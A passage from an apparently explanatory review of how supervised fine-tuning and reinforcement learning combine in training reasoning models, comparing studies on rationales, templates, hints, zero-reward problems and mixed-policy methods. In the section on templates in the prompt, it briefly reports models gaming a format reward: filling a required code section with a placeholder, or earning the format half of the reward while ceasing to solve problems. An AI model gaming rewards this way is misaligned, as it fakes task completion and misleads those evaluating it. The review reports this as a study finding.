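3. Link different names for the same thing. "BHP Group Limited" and "the group" are the same company, and its financial year ends on 30 June.
4. Compare the two meanings and decide. The company, the quantity and the date all match, so the answer is yes.

Comparing digits would not be enough, because someone has to decide whether two entries with the same number count as one fact. In the same table, 5,065,820,556 is both the closing number of shares for 2023 and the opening number for 2024.

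Pang and colleagues collected 110,000 pairs of numbers from 544 annual reports of Chinese companies. Eight professional annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 pairs, and two financial experts checked them. The other 100,000 pairs had only yes-or-no answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on 20,000 new pairs from annual reports and 20,000 from share prospectuses, a type of document that was not in the training data.

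| Training | Annual reports (F1) | Prospectuses (F1) | Average F1 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 100,000 answers | 63.6 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| SFT on 10,000 rationales | 59.4 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 79.2 |
| RL alone | 77.1 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| RL with rationales as hints | 79.5 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 89.1 |
| SFT on 10,000 rationales, then RL | 83.2 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 90.3 |
| SFT on 1,000 rationales, then RL | 82.3 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 89.8 |
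| SFT on 1,000 rationales, 25% wrong, then RL | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 90.0 |

F1 combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the model finds). It is more informative than accuracy here because the published scores imply that only about 24% of the test pairs match. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be about 76% accurate but have an F1 of zero. The hint method puts parts of the human rationales into the prompt during training and varies how much the model sees.

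SFT-then-RL did best on both kinds of document. It beat RL alone by 6.1 points on annual reports but only 2.1 on prospectuses, an average of 4.1. Some of what the model learned from the rationales was probably specific to annual reports. The four steps are the same for both kinds of document, so if SFT had mainly taught a general procedure, more of the advantage should have carried over to prospectuses.

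### Fewer rationales, and wrong ones

Cutting the number of rationales from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered F1 by 1.2 points. For the run with wrong rationales, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a quarter of the 1,000 to reach the opposite verdict. That run scored 0.7 points below the run with all 10,000 rationales and slightly above the run with 1,000 unaltered ones.

Before RL, the model scored 59.4 on annual reports after SFT on 10,000 rationales and 49.1 after SFT on 1,000. RL reduced that gap to 0.9 points, much as it reduced the differences caused by corrupted GSM8K solutions in Misra and colleagues' experiments.

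Pang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning pattern matters more than the quantity or quality of the rationales. Their results show that quantity and quality matter little within this range. But they can't show how much the pattern contributes, because it was the same in all these runs. Measuring its contribution would require keeping the same questions and changing the pattern, for instance by having annotators explain each verdict in free prose. Testing far fewer than 1,000 rationales would also help.

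### A model writes the rationales

Pang and colleagues come closer to such a test with PARO (Pattern-Aware LLMs as Rationale Annotators). People write the steps and two worked examples, and a large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, writes the rationales for 1,000 questions. The prompt leaves out the correct answer so that the model can't work backwards from it. (STaR's hints did the opposite and gave the answer away.)

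Under the instructions for the number-matching task, the model analyses what each value means, then compares the values by time, subject, scope and entity, and answers "no" if any of these differ.

Another test of PARO used bank transactions, which a model has to sort into 62 categories such as tax payment or salary. Following the template, the model first determines whether the account holder is a company or a person and whether money came in or went out. It then looks for keywords in the memo, considers who the other party is, and picks the best category. A payment to a tax authority, for example, belongs in a tax category.

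For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of Qwen3-8B on either human rationales or the internal traces that the large model wrote without a template. RL followed every SFT run.

| Source of the rationales | Number matching, annual reports (F1) | Bank transactions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (RL alone) | 77.1 | – |
| 1,000 internal traces from the large model | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| 1,000 human rationales | 82.3 | 87.2 |
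| 10,000 human rationales | 83.2 | – |
| 1,000 PARO rationales | 83.6 | 87.9 |

The same large model wrote the PARO rationales and the internal traces, so PARO's lead of 4.2 and 2.3 points can't come from a more knowledgeable teacher. This is the best evidence in the paper that the template itself helps. But length could also explain the lead. Internal traces tend to be long and messy, and Pang and colleagues limited outputs to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing, which may have cut many of them short. Asking the large model for short rationales without prescribed steps would separate the effect of the template from that of length.

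Pang and colleagues stress that PARO matches a human dataset ten times as large, but 1,000 human rationales already worked nearly as well as 10,000, so most of that tenfold saving doesn't depend on PARO. PARO itself reduces the number of human-written rationales from 1,000 to two, though an expert still has to know which steps to prescribe. DeepSeek similarly divided the rewriting of R1's cold-start traces between people and a model.

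### Where a response could have gone the other way

To find out what the models had learned, Pang and colleagues looked for forking tokens, the points in a response where a different word would have led to a different answer. The idea comes from work on entropy, which measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t_{<i}) \log P(v \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $v$ ranges over the tokens that could come next and $t_{<i}$ is the text so far. Entropy is near zero at most positions and high at a few. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) applied RL updates only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and found that these tokens accounted for most of the gains in reasoning.

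High entropy doesn't always mark a real decision, though. A model may hesitate between "company" and "company's" when the choice makes no difference to the answer. Pang and colleagues therefore tested the consequences of each choice:

1. They took the five positions with the highest entropy in a response.
2. At each position, they replaced the token with each of the three likeliest alternatives.
3. After each replacement, the model wrote ten continuations.
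4. A position counted as forking if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer.

For example, if changing "2024" to "2023" turned eight of ten continuations from "yes" to "no", the year would be a forking token. The method uses up to 150 continuations per response.

After SFT-then-RL, the common forking tokens included "different", "not", "no", "annual" and "operating income". After RL alone or RL with hints, they were more often words such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT-then-RL made the model follow the task's procedure more closely.

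The evidence is indirect. Words like "no" and "different" are often the verdict itself, so replacing them changes the answer almost by definition, regardless of the earlier reasoning. "Annual" and "operating income" are stronger evidence because the model was choosing between interpretations of a number at those points. SFT also taught the model the annotators' vocabulary, and a model trained with RL alone might make the same comparison in other words, such as a sentence that starts with "but".

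Pang and colleagues don't report how often a response goes through all four steps, how often repeated samples agree, or how often the steps support the verdict. Rahman and colleagues' faithfulness score could measure the last of these. The study therefore shows that rationales improved accuracy, but not whether they made the reasoning more consistent.

### How much "RL alone" had already learned

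Qwen3-8B could already reason before this experiment, because Qwen had trained its smaller models to imitate its larger ones. That training included SFT, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), so the run that Pang and colleagues call pure RL started from a model that had already had SFT. Their experiment tests whether a model that has already learned to imitate general reasoning benefits from training on more traces for a specific task.

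It is also unclear how much data that run used. Pang and colleagues write that RL alone used the 10,000 questions that had rationales, without showing the model the rationales, but their results table marks it as using the set of 100,000. The comparison with SFT-then-RL is reasonably fair if the table is right, but if the text is right, RL alone had a tenth of the questions, and more data might have closed some or all of the gap.

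Yes-or-no questions also suit RL unusually well, because even a model that guesses is often right and so earns rewards from the start. *Cell-o1* (2025) describes a harder task, labeling several biological cells together. RL failed when it started from a purely pretrained model. The model kept making formatting errors and assigning wrong labels, its rewards were zero or negative, and it stopped improving. SFT on another model's reasoning traces solved the problem.

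RL often rewards bad reasoning on yes-or-no questions, because a response can easily reach the right answer even if it misreads a date, for example. A template might therefore improve the reasoning steps more than the score, which would be a good reason to use one even when RL alone is nearly as accurate.

### When RL changes the procedure

According to Pang and colleagues, SFT supplies the procedure and RL trains the model to apply it well. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Zipping the Thought* that RL can also change the procedure.

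Their problems are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Suppose there is 1 whelk, three times as many celery sticks as whelks, and four times as many cats as celery sticks. The researchers compared three ways of writing the solution:

| Type of trace | Steps written |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, then 3 × 4 = 12 |
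| Composed | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Implicit | 3 × 4 = 12, with no sign of where the 3 came from |

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were fine-tuned on composed or implicit traces that covered two operations per line, using problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations. The models could then solve much longer problems, but only if the number of operations was even. With an odd number, one operation is left over, and accuracy was close to the chance level of 1 in 23. No trace had shown a single operation on its own line, and SFT did not teach the models to split a pair.

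The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, rewarding only the final answer. Both models learned to solve problems with an odd number of operations, including problems far longer than those in training.

The models learned a small change. In the printed examples, they still handle operations two at a time and do the leftover one at the end. One Llama response kept the two-operation format for the last step by multiplying by 1 before adding 2. Responses became longer when the reward began to rise and then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first split the pairs into single steps and later went back to pairs wherever they could, although length alone is weak evidence for this.

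When the researchers ran RL on problems with an even number of operations, response length hardly changed, so RL seems to have altered the procedure only where it didn't work. In number matching, the four steps fit every question, so RL is less likely to change them. On a task with exceptions that the template's author didn't foresee, RL might find a better procedure, and the model would then stop following the human-written one.

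These results don't support skipping SFT. When Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers without steps, RL did not improve them. But that fine-tuning may have taught the models to stop writing out their work, so the result doesn't show how RL would do on the original models.

The study also has practical lessons for writing templates. Models needed more training examples when traces packed more operations into each step, and the same was true with rewritten solutions to 5,586 real math problems. Models generalized to longer problems when they worked forwards or, with more data, backwards from the question, but not when the traces solved separate chunks and combined them later. At least for chains like these, small steps that each use the previous result are the safest choice.

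Models need to practice the whole procedure, not just each step separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared RL on individual skills with RL on tasks that combine them, for the same number of training steps. Models trained on the individual skills did not learn to combine them, whereas training on the combined tasks exposed models to both the skills and how to combine them.

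### Templates that steer the model's samples

A template can also guide RL without an SFT stage. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *TemplateRL*, start from five general actions defined by people:

- dividing a problem into parts
- reflecting on earlier work
- analysing the problem's structure and constraints
- taking a single reasoning step
- reasoning through a series of connected steps

A search program tries sequences of these actions on 500 math problems and keeps the best sequence for each, producing 103 different templates. During RL, the model counts the conditions in each new question, and the program retrieves the two templates whose original problems had the most similar counts. The model then writes its solution one action at a time.

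For example, one question is to find the distance between the points (2, 1, −4) and (5, 8, −3). One template has the model split the problem into coordinate differences of 3, 7 and 1 and then calculate √59. Another adds a check at the end. Since the templates vary from question to question, the method is meant for adaptive tasks, not for making every solution follow the same steps.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TemplateRL averaged 55.8% on five math tests, compared with 43.8% for ordinary GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO's training reward fell from 0.3 to almost zero after 100 steps, while TemplateRL's stayed above 0.25. Better samples during RL can apparently give a weak model some of the benefits of a cold start.

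The size of the benefit is less certain. The headline 99% gain on AIME 2024 is a rise from 5 correct answers to 10 on a 30-problem test. The GRPO baseline was also fairly weak. Liu and colleagues' direct-RL model, trained from the same base, averaged 48.7% on the same tests.

Some of the gain had little to do with choosing a procedure. On three of the tests, GRPO averaged 49.3%, while TemplateRL reached 55.9% when its only action was to reason in connected steps. With all five actions it reached 64.7%, so more than two fifths of the improvement came with a single action.

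The templates may also have helped during the tests. Wu and colleagues describe retrieving them at inference, and on Qwen3-32B this raised pass@16 on graduate-level science questions from 76.8% to 82.8% without any training. Finding out what the model itself had learned would require testing it without templates.

Template quality seems to matter. The model averaged 42.9% on AIME and AMC, another math competition, when it wrote its own template before each solution, compared with 35.9% for GRPO and 55.4% with templates found by search. However, people wrote only the five actions, and Wu and colleagues leave expert-written templates to future work. In a related method, from *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model breaks each question into sub-questions instead.

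### Templates in the prompt

The simplest option is to describe the procedure in the prompt and let RL reward the model for using it. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B five times on the same set of about 30,000 math problems, changing only the instructions and the matching tags. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the format. One prompt told the model to use relevant examples but contained none.

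| The prompt asks for | Average with the prompt but no RL (%) | Average after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| A plan | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Code | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Relevant knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Examples | 26.1 | 47.6 |

The base model averaged 40.6% on the same five tests without special instructions, so none of the prompts helped before RL. The examples prompt scored low because the model produced no usable code on a coding test. After RL, the models mostly reasoned as instructed. For instance, the one trained to plan wrote a numbered list of steps and then carried them out. The instructions changed the style of reasoning more clearly than its accuracy, since four of the five models finished within about two points of each other.

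The models could also follow the format without following the procedure. With the code prompt, Qwen2.5-7B often solved the problem in ordinary prose and then filled the code section with a comment that no code was needed.

Weaker models had more trouble. With the planning prompt, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to earn the format reward and largely stopped working out the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B's average fell from 31.9% to 13.2%, and it scored zero on all three math tests. The format reward was half the total, so a model could earn that half without answering correctly. With Bansal and colleagues' bonus of 0.1, much more of the reward would have depended on correct answers.

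A prompt may also fail if the procedure is too unfamiliar. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model to build a small database and look up facts in it as it reasoned. Direct RL didn't work, even with a dedicated prompt and format rewards. The model had trouble writing valid traces and went back to relying on knowledge from earlier training. A little SFT was enough to fix this. RL runs from early SFT checkpoints scored lower at first but eventually did about as well as runs from later ones.

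Comparing numbers in a report is probably much closer to what Qwen3-8B could already do, so it would be a good task for testing RL without the SFT stage, with PARO's instructions and two examples in the prompt. Pang and colleagues don't report such a run. If it also reached an F1 of about 83 on annual reports, the model would need the template but not the SFT.

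## Problems the starting model never solves

RL gets a signal from yes-or-no questions from the start, but none from a problem on which every attempt fails. Problems that the model always fails are the hardest test for direct RL and the best argument for supervised fine-tuning before RL.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma describes a run on a task the model could not do at all, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma also notes that a flat reward is normal at the start of a run, so a developer has to work out whether the model is learning slowly or not at all.

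### What a run of failures proves

Researchers usually find unsolved problems by sampling a model several times on each question and keeping the questions it never gets right. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a question "zero-hit" if every rollout in the current budget fails, so a question can lose the label when the budget grows.

A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. This table gives the success rate at which a model would still fail every attempt one time in twenty:

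| Attempts, all failed | Success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a question that a model solves 5% of the time. The model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but eight rollouts will all fail about two times in three. A set of questions with no successes in eight rollouts therefore mixes hard questions with questions the model failed by chance. The untrained model would solve some of them on a second try, so a fair test of any remedy should also resample the untrained model.

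Failure on a whole family of similar problems is stronger evidence. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of puzzles in which a model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures mean its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. The rate may not be zero, but it is far too low for ordinary RL with 16 rollouts per question to work.

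### A long plateau, then sudden learning

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems that Sun and colleagues built to test whether RL can teach a model something new. They come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape. A program can remove a color from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot down different paths. In the HAS family, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented a text format for these programs, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining.

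Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on 742 of these puzzles, learned nothing when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by warming up the model with partial credit, then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family of puzzles.

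The model probably solved some puzzles during the plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would give about four correct programs per step. Each success makes later ones more likely, but growth from such a low rate can be invisible on a graph for a long time. Verma's run, by contrast, had no successes to build on. A developer who sees a flat reward should therefore count the successful rollouts before giving up.

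Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and on a task of simulating bouncing balls. But on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems, partial credit rose modestly and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, got a more negative result on a graph-search task. They tried methods that give denser rewards, encourage varied responses, or assign credit to individual steps more accurately, but none worked when the starting model never produced a correct answer. They had to write their own versions of several methods, which may not match the originals. Partial credit probably helps only when improving the partial score leads towards a full solution, which seems to have been true of HAS but not of PREPEND.

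When Prakash and Buvanesh added easier problems to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones, with no change to the RL algorithm. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that bringing a problem within the model's reach is enough to make mixed groups possible. Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model likewise learned to solve its hardest levels by training on easier ones.

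The easier problems have to be relevant to the harder ones. Sun and colleagues also tried training a model to solve HAS without partial credit, starting with basic puzzles and then moving to one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for HAS, but puzzles that treat colors as binary digits did not.

DELTA shows that a model can learn to solve problems it almost never solved before, without SFT on those problems. As with Magistral Medium, though, the model had already been instruction-tuned, and the prompt explained the programming language and included an example.

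### A short round of SFT

SFT is the more common remedy for a low success rate. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 50 kinds of question about graphs, from counting nodes to finding a route that visits every node once. On some of the hardest kinds, the models often got every rollout wrong.

For the warm-up, they took 100 questions of each kind and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each one eight times, or more where too few answers were correct. They kept about 4,500 correct solutions, fine-tuned the smaller models on them, and then ran 300 steps of GRPO on the full set of 100,000 questions.

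With the warm-up, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 59.8%, compared with 50.1% for RL alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit depended on task difficulty. On the hardest group, the warm-up raised the final score from 13.7% to 23.6%. On the easiest, RL alone scored slightly higher, at 96.9% compared with 95.1%.

This fits the zero-signal argument, but the starting models could already solve a few of the hardest tasks. The larger model solved 3.3% of them, and RL alone quadrupled that rate. The smaller model's rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6% during the warm-up. With five rollouts per task, and if all the tasks were equally hard, that rise would increase the share of groups with both successes and failures from 6% to 21%.

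Changing the RL settings also helped. When Guo and colleagues trained the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model only on the two harder groups of tasks, its score on the hardest group rose from 7.6% to 17.4%. They attribute this to easy questions dominating the original run. But the new run also allowed longer responses and used 16 rollouts per question instead of five. The extra rollouts alone would raise the initial share of questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts from 21% to 53%. Some of the apparent need for SFT may therefore be a need for more rollouts or a better choice of questions.

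### Traces from a teacher that sees the answer

A warm-up like G1's requires a stronger model that can solve at least some of the hard questions. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *RETOOLSQL* by showing the answer to the model that wrote the traces. Their task was to turn questions about a database into SQL queries, where a query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as a reference query.

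They prepared the SFT data for Gemma 4 31B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, as follows:

1. The model attempted each training question 16 times. The questions it always got wrong formed what they call the all-wrong band.
2. For each question in this band, they put the reference query in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning that leads to a correct query. The teacher appears to have been the same model.
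3. They ran the final query and kept the trace only if it returned the right rows. They also removed traces that gave away the reference query.
4. For the other questions, they used the model's own correct traces, written without help.

STaR's hints worked in much the same way. Kakkar and colleagues tested each stage on 1,534 questions about databases that were not in the training set:

| Training | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 16 (%) |
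|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| SFT | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| RL | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 74.3 | 81.9 |

SFT added about 67 questions to those the model could solve within 16 attempts, while RL alone added about five. The test databases were new, so SFT must have taught the model something more general than the reference queries. RL alone had few useful examples to learn from because the 31-billion-parameter model tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time. Of the 192 groups of attempts sampled per step, typically only 1 to 15 contained different outcomes.

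After RL, the model that had SFT first could solve about 73 more questions within 16 attempts than the model trained with RL alone, but it answered only about 10 more correctly on a single attempt. With one run reported for each method, a difference of 10 questions could easily be noise. SFT clearly increased the number of questions the model could sometimes solve, but RL then made it reliable on few of the additional ones.

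### Expert solutions as a source of rewards

SFT on good solutions can also make a model worse. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning and solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Their method, SRL, uses the solutions to reward individual steps.

R1's solutions come in numbered steps. In SRL, the model sees the question and the steps so far, thinks in its own words, and writes the next step. The thinking doesn't affect the reward, which measures how closely the step matches R1's:

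$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of matching elements in the two texts, and $T$ is their combined length. The reward is −1 if the model's output does not follow the required format. Because different attempts usually match R1's step to different degrees, GRPO gets a signal even when no attempt would lead to the right answer.

The measure is crude because it compares steps character by character, so a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. If the expert's step in the baker's problem is "48 − 31 = 17", the wrong step "48 − 31 = 18" scores 0.92, while "24 − 7 = 17", which belongs to another correct solution, scores 0.78.

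Even so, it worked better than imitation. These are averages over seven scores from four math tests:

| Training on the same question set | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| RL on final answers | 24.5 |
| SFT on R1's reasoning | 16.6 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 16.3 |
| SFT on R1's solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| RL from partly completed solutions | 26.6 |
| SRL | 26.9 |
| SRL, then RL on final answers | 28.3 |

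(The paper prints SRL's average as 27.6, but the seven scores add up to an average of 26.9.)

SFT on these solutions made the model much worse, and RL did not repair the damage. Rewarding the model for approximating the same solutions made it somewhat better. A thousand long, difficult solutions may be bad SFT data for a model of this size, so the result doesn't show that every warm-up would fail.

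R³ did almost as well as SRL. It starts the model from a mostly completed solution, rewards only the final answer, and gradually moves the starting point back towards the question. So SRL's detailed step rewards may matter less than letting the model practise from positions where it can succeed. The gains are also modest, and several of the seven scores come from single attempts at 30-problem tests, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

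Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SRL needs solutions that divide neatly into steps and a model that can already follow instructions well enough to attempt them.

### Hints during practice

A hint can raise the success rate during training, but the model has to answer questions without it afterwards. To address this, two methods from 2026 have the model attempt a hard question with a hint and, if it succeeds, train it on its own response as if the hint had not been given.

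In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, the hints are sub-questions from a second model, the decomposer. The researchers trained it with RL, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without examples of good sub-questions. They rewarded the decomposer if another copy of the model, given the question and the sub-questions, reached the right answer at least once in several attempts.

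The sub-questions were short and general. In one problem, a class has 50 students, of whom 28 take part in a math program, 21 are in the science club and 6 do neither, and the task is to find how many do both. The decomposer's sub-questions were how to apply set theory to the information and how to set up equations between the sets. The solver still had to do the calculation (28 + 21 − 44 = 5).

During RL, the solver trained on hinted responses only when its success rate on a question was low. It averaged 26.5% on eight math tests, compared with 20.9% before training and 23.4% with ordinary GRPO. Raising GRPO's rollouts from 32 to 64 gave 23.2%, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. SFT on another model's solutions lowered the average to 18.3%, or to 17.7% when the sub-questions were added to those solutions.

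This remedy is attractive because no stronger model supplied the hints, but it can't help with every question. If the solver still fails every time when given sub-questions, the decomposer gets no reward either and can improve only by training on other questions.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) takes its hints from written solutions and adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each question. RGPO cuts each solution into equal pieces. The model gets no hints in the first pass through the data. After each pass, RGPO reveals one more piece if all attempts at the question failed, and hides one if any succeeded. It uses a hinted response for training only if that response gets a higher reward than every unhinted one.

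Suppose the model makes $K$ attempts without a hint, each with success probability $p$, and $K_g$ attempts with one, each with success probability $s$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

If the model's success rate per attempt is $p=0.001$, eight attempts without hints have a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success. If four of the eight include a hint that raises their success rate to 10%, the chance rises to 35%. It would still be 34% if $p$ were zero.

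Phan and colleagues tested this in a simulation where hard problems require four decisions that the model can initially only guess. After three passes, GRPO scored 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones, while RGPO scored 99.5% on the hard ones. RGPO accepted only about seven hinted responses per run, which were enough because the same decisions recur across problems in the simulation. This assumption favors RGPO and may hold less well for real mathematics.

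The simulation also shows how hints can fail. The written solutions were deliberately wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision, and a model trained to imitate them scored only 12.8% on hard problems. A model that always saw the full solution learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy fell to chance when the solution was removed.

RGPO averaged 26.8% over four tests of real math problems with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from the easier tests. RGPO led by 11 points on MATH-500 but by 0.8 points (5.1% to 4.3%) on AIME 2024, where the model almost always fails.

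### What has to be added

Each successful remedy either gave the model more information about its failures or made success more likely:

| Remedy | What it adds | How the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Correct traces from a larger model | SFT before RL |
| ReToolSQL | Reference queries | SFT before RL, on traces written with the query in view |
| SRL | R1's solutions | Rewards for similar steps |
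| Sub-questions | Hints from a model trained on final answers | RL, plus training on its own hinted successes |
| RGPO | Parts of written solutions | RL, plus training on its own hinted successes |
| DELTA | Results of individual tests, or related puzzles | Rewards |

So a model can get the added information without SFT before RL. Deng and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence, because SFT and SRL used the same solutions and only SRL helped. The model in DELTA did not even need worked solutions to the puzzles.

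However, these alternatives still depend partly on SFT. The sub-question method and RGPO both use an SFT loss during RL, although on the model's own responses. Apart from Qwen2.5-3B in the RGPO experiment, the main language models in these studies had already been instruction-tuned. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a model needs SFT on a particular kind of hard problem than about whether it needs any SFT.

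These studies also don't show which remedy is best, because each used different models and problems, and many of the "unsolved" problems had success rates of a few percent. DELTA's puzzles would suit a direct comparison because the starting model's success rate is close to zero and a program can check every solution. Researchers could give one copy of the model a few hundred worked programs through SFT, a second copy the same programs as hints, and a third only partial credit, and compare the three copies at equal compute on both HAS and PREPEND.

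## Whole training pipelines compared in mathematics, vision and tool use

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many alternatives to SFT-then-RL and direct RL that combine imitation of worked solutions with RL in a single stage. Many of the papers on these mixed methods reported better results than SFT-then-RL. If those results were right, developers would still need worked solutions, but not a separate SFT stage.

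Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to software bugs that had weakened the SFT models used for comparison. Once they fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL beat every mixed method they compared in mathematics.

### How a mixed method works

LUFFY, one of the best-known mixed methods, adds a stronger model's solution to GRPO's group of rollouts. If a model fails a question in all seven of its attempts, those attempts alone give no training signal. LUFFY adds a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 as an eighth response, which raises the group's mean reward to 1/8. Under the standard GRPO formula, R1's solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the update moves the model towards R1's solution.

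The model would rarely have written many of R1's tokens itself. LUFFY therefore replaces the probability $\pi$ that the model gives to each of these tokens with

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \lambda}$$

which rises fastest near zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases $f$ by 0.076, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases $f$ by only 0.001. The model therefore gains most from learning the tokens it finds unlikely.

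Other methods also mix SFT with RL. ReLIFT alternates between the two, using SFT on questions that the model fails. SRFT adds an SFT loss to the RL loss in every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. HPT uses SFT on a question if every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise.

### Two bugs that made SFT look worse

Training software often splits a batch of examples into micro-batches that fit in a GPU's memory, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can move part of this work to the computer's main memory. In September 2024, a change to that feature introduced a bug that used only the first micro-batch's gradient in the update. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect.

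The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, another training framework, averaged the loss. It should have averaged over all the response tokens in a batch, but it averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

The DeepSpeed bug affected only the SFT baselines, because the mixed methods ran on different software. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and compared the results with SFT in an independent framework, verl:

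| SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent framework | 53.8 |

The last two rows match closely, which is good evidence that the fixes are right. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. Using the other papers' settings raised the SFT score by 5.5 points.

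These errors all make SFT look less useful than it is, so they are a bigger concern for studies that found little benefit from SFT than for studies that found a large one.

### The corrected comparison in mathematics

All the methods in the next table trained on about 46,000 math questions with solutions from R1. The "other subjects" column shows the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

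| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT, as reported | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT, as reported | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT, as reported | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

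In mathematics, SFT-then-RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Outside mathematics, SRFT still led by 2.6 points.

Extra compute doesn't explain the result. When Limozin and colleagues cut the RL stage from 500 steps to 50 and raised its learning rate, Qwen still averaged 55.6% in mathematics. This shorter recipe used about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

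The exact margins are less certain. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Their LUFFY run on Qwen scored 3.8 points below the published 50.1%. Their Llama runs used a long prompt that earlier papers had avoided because the model couldn't follow it, and this may have lowered both methods' scores. But the other three papers used a simpler prompt, and their Llama scores were also far below 43.7%.

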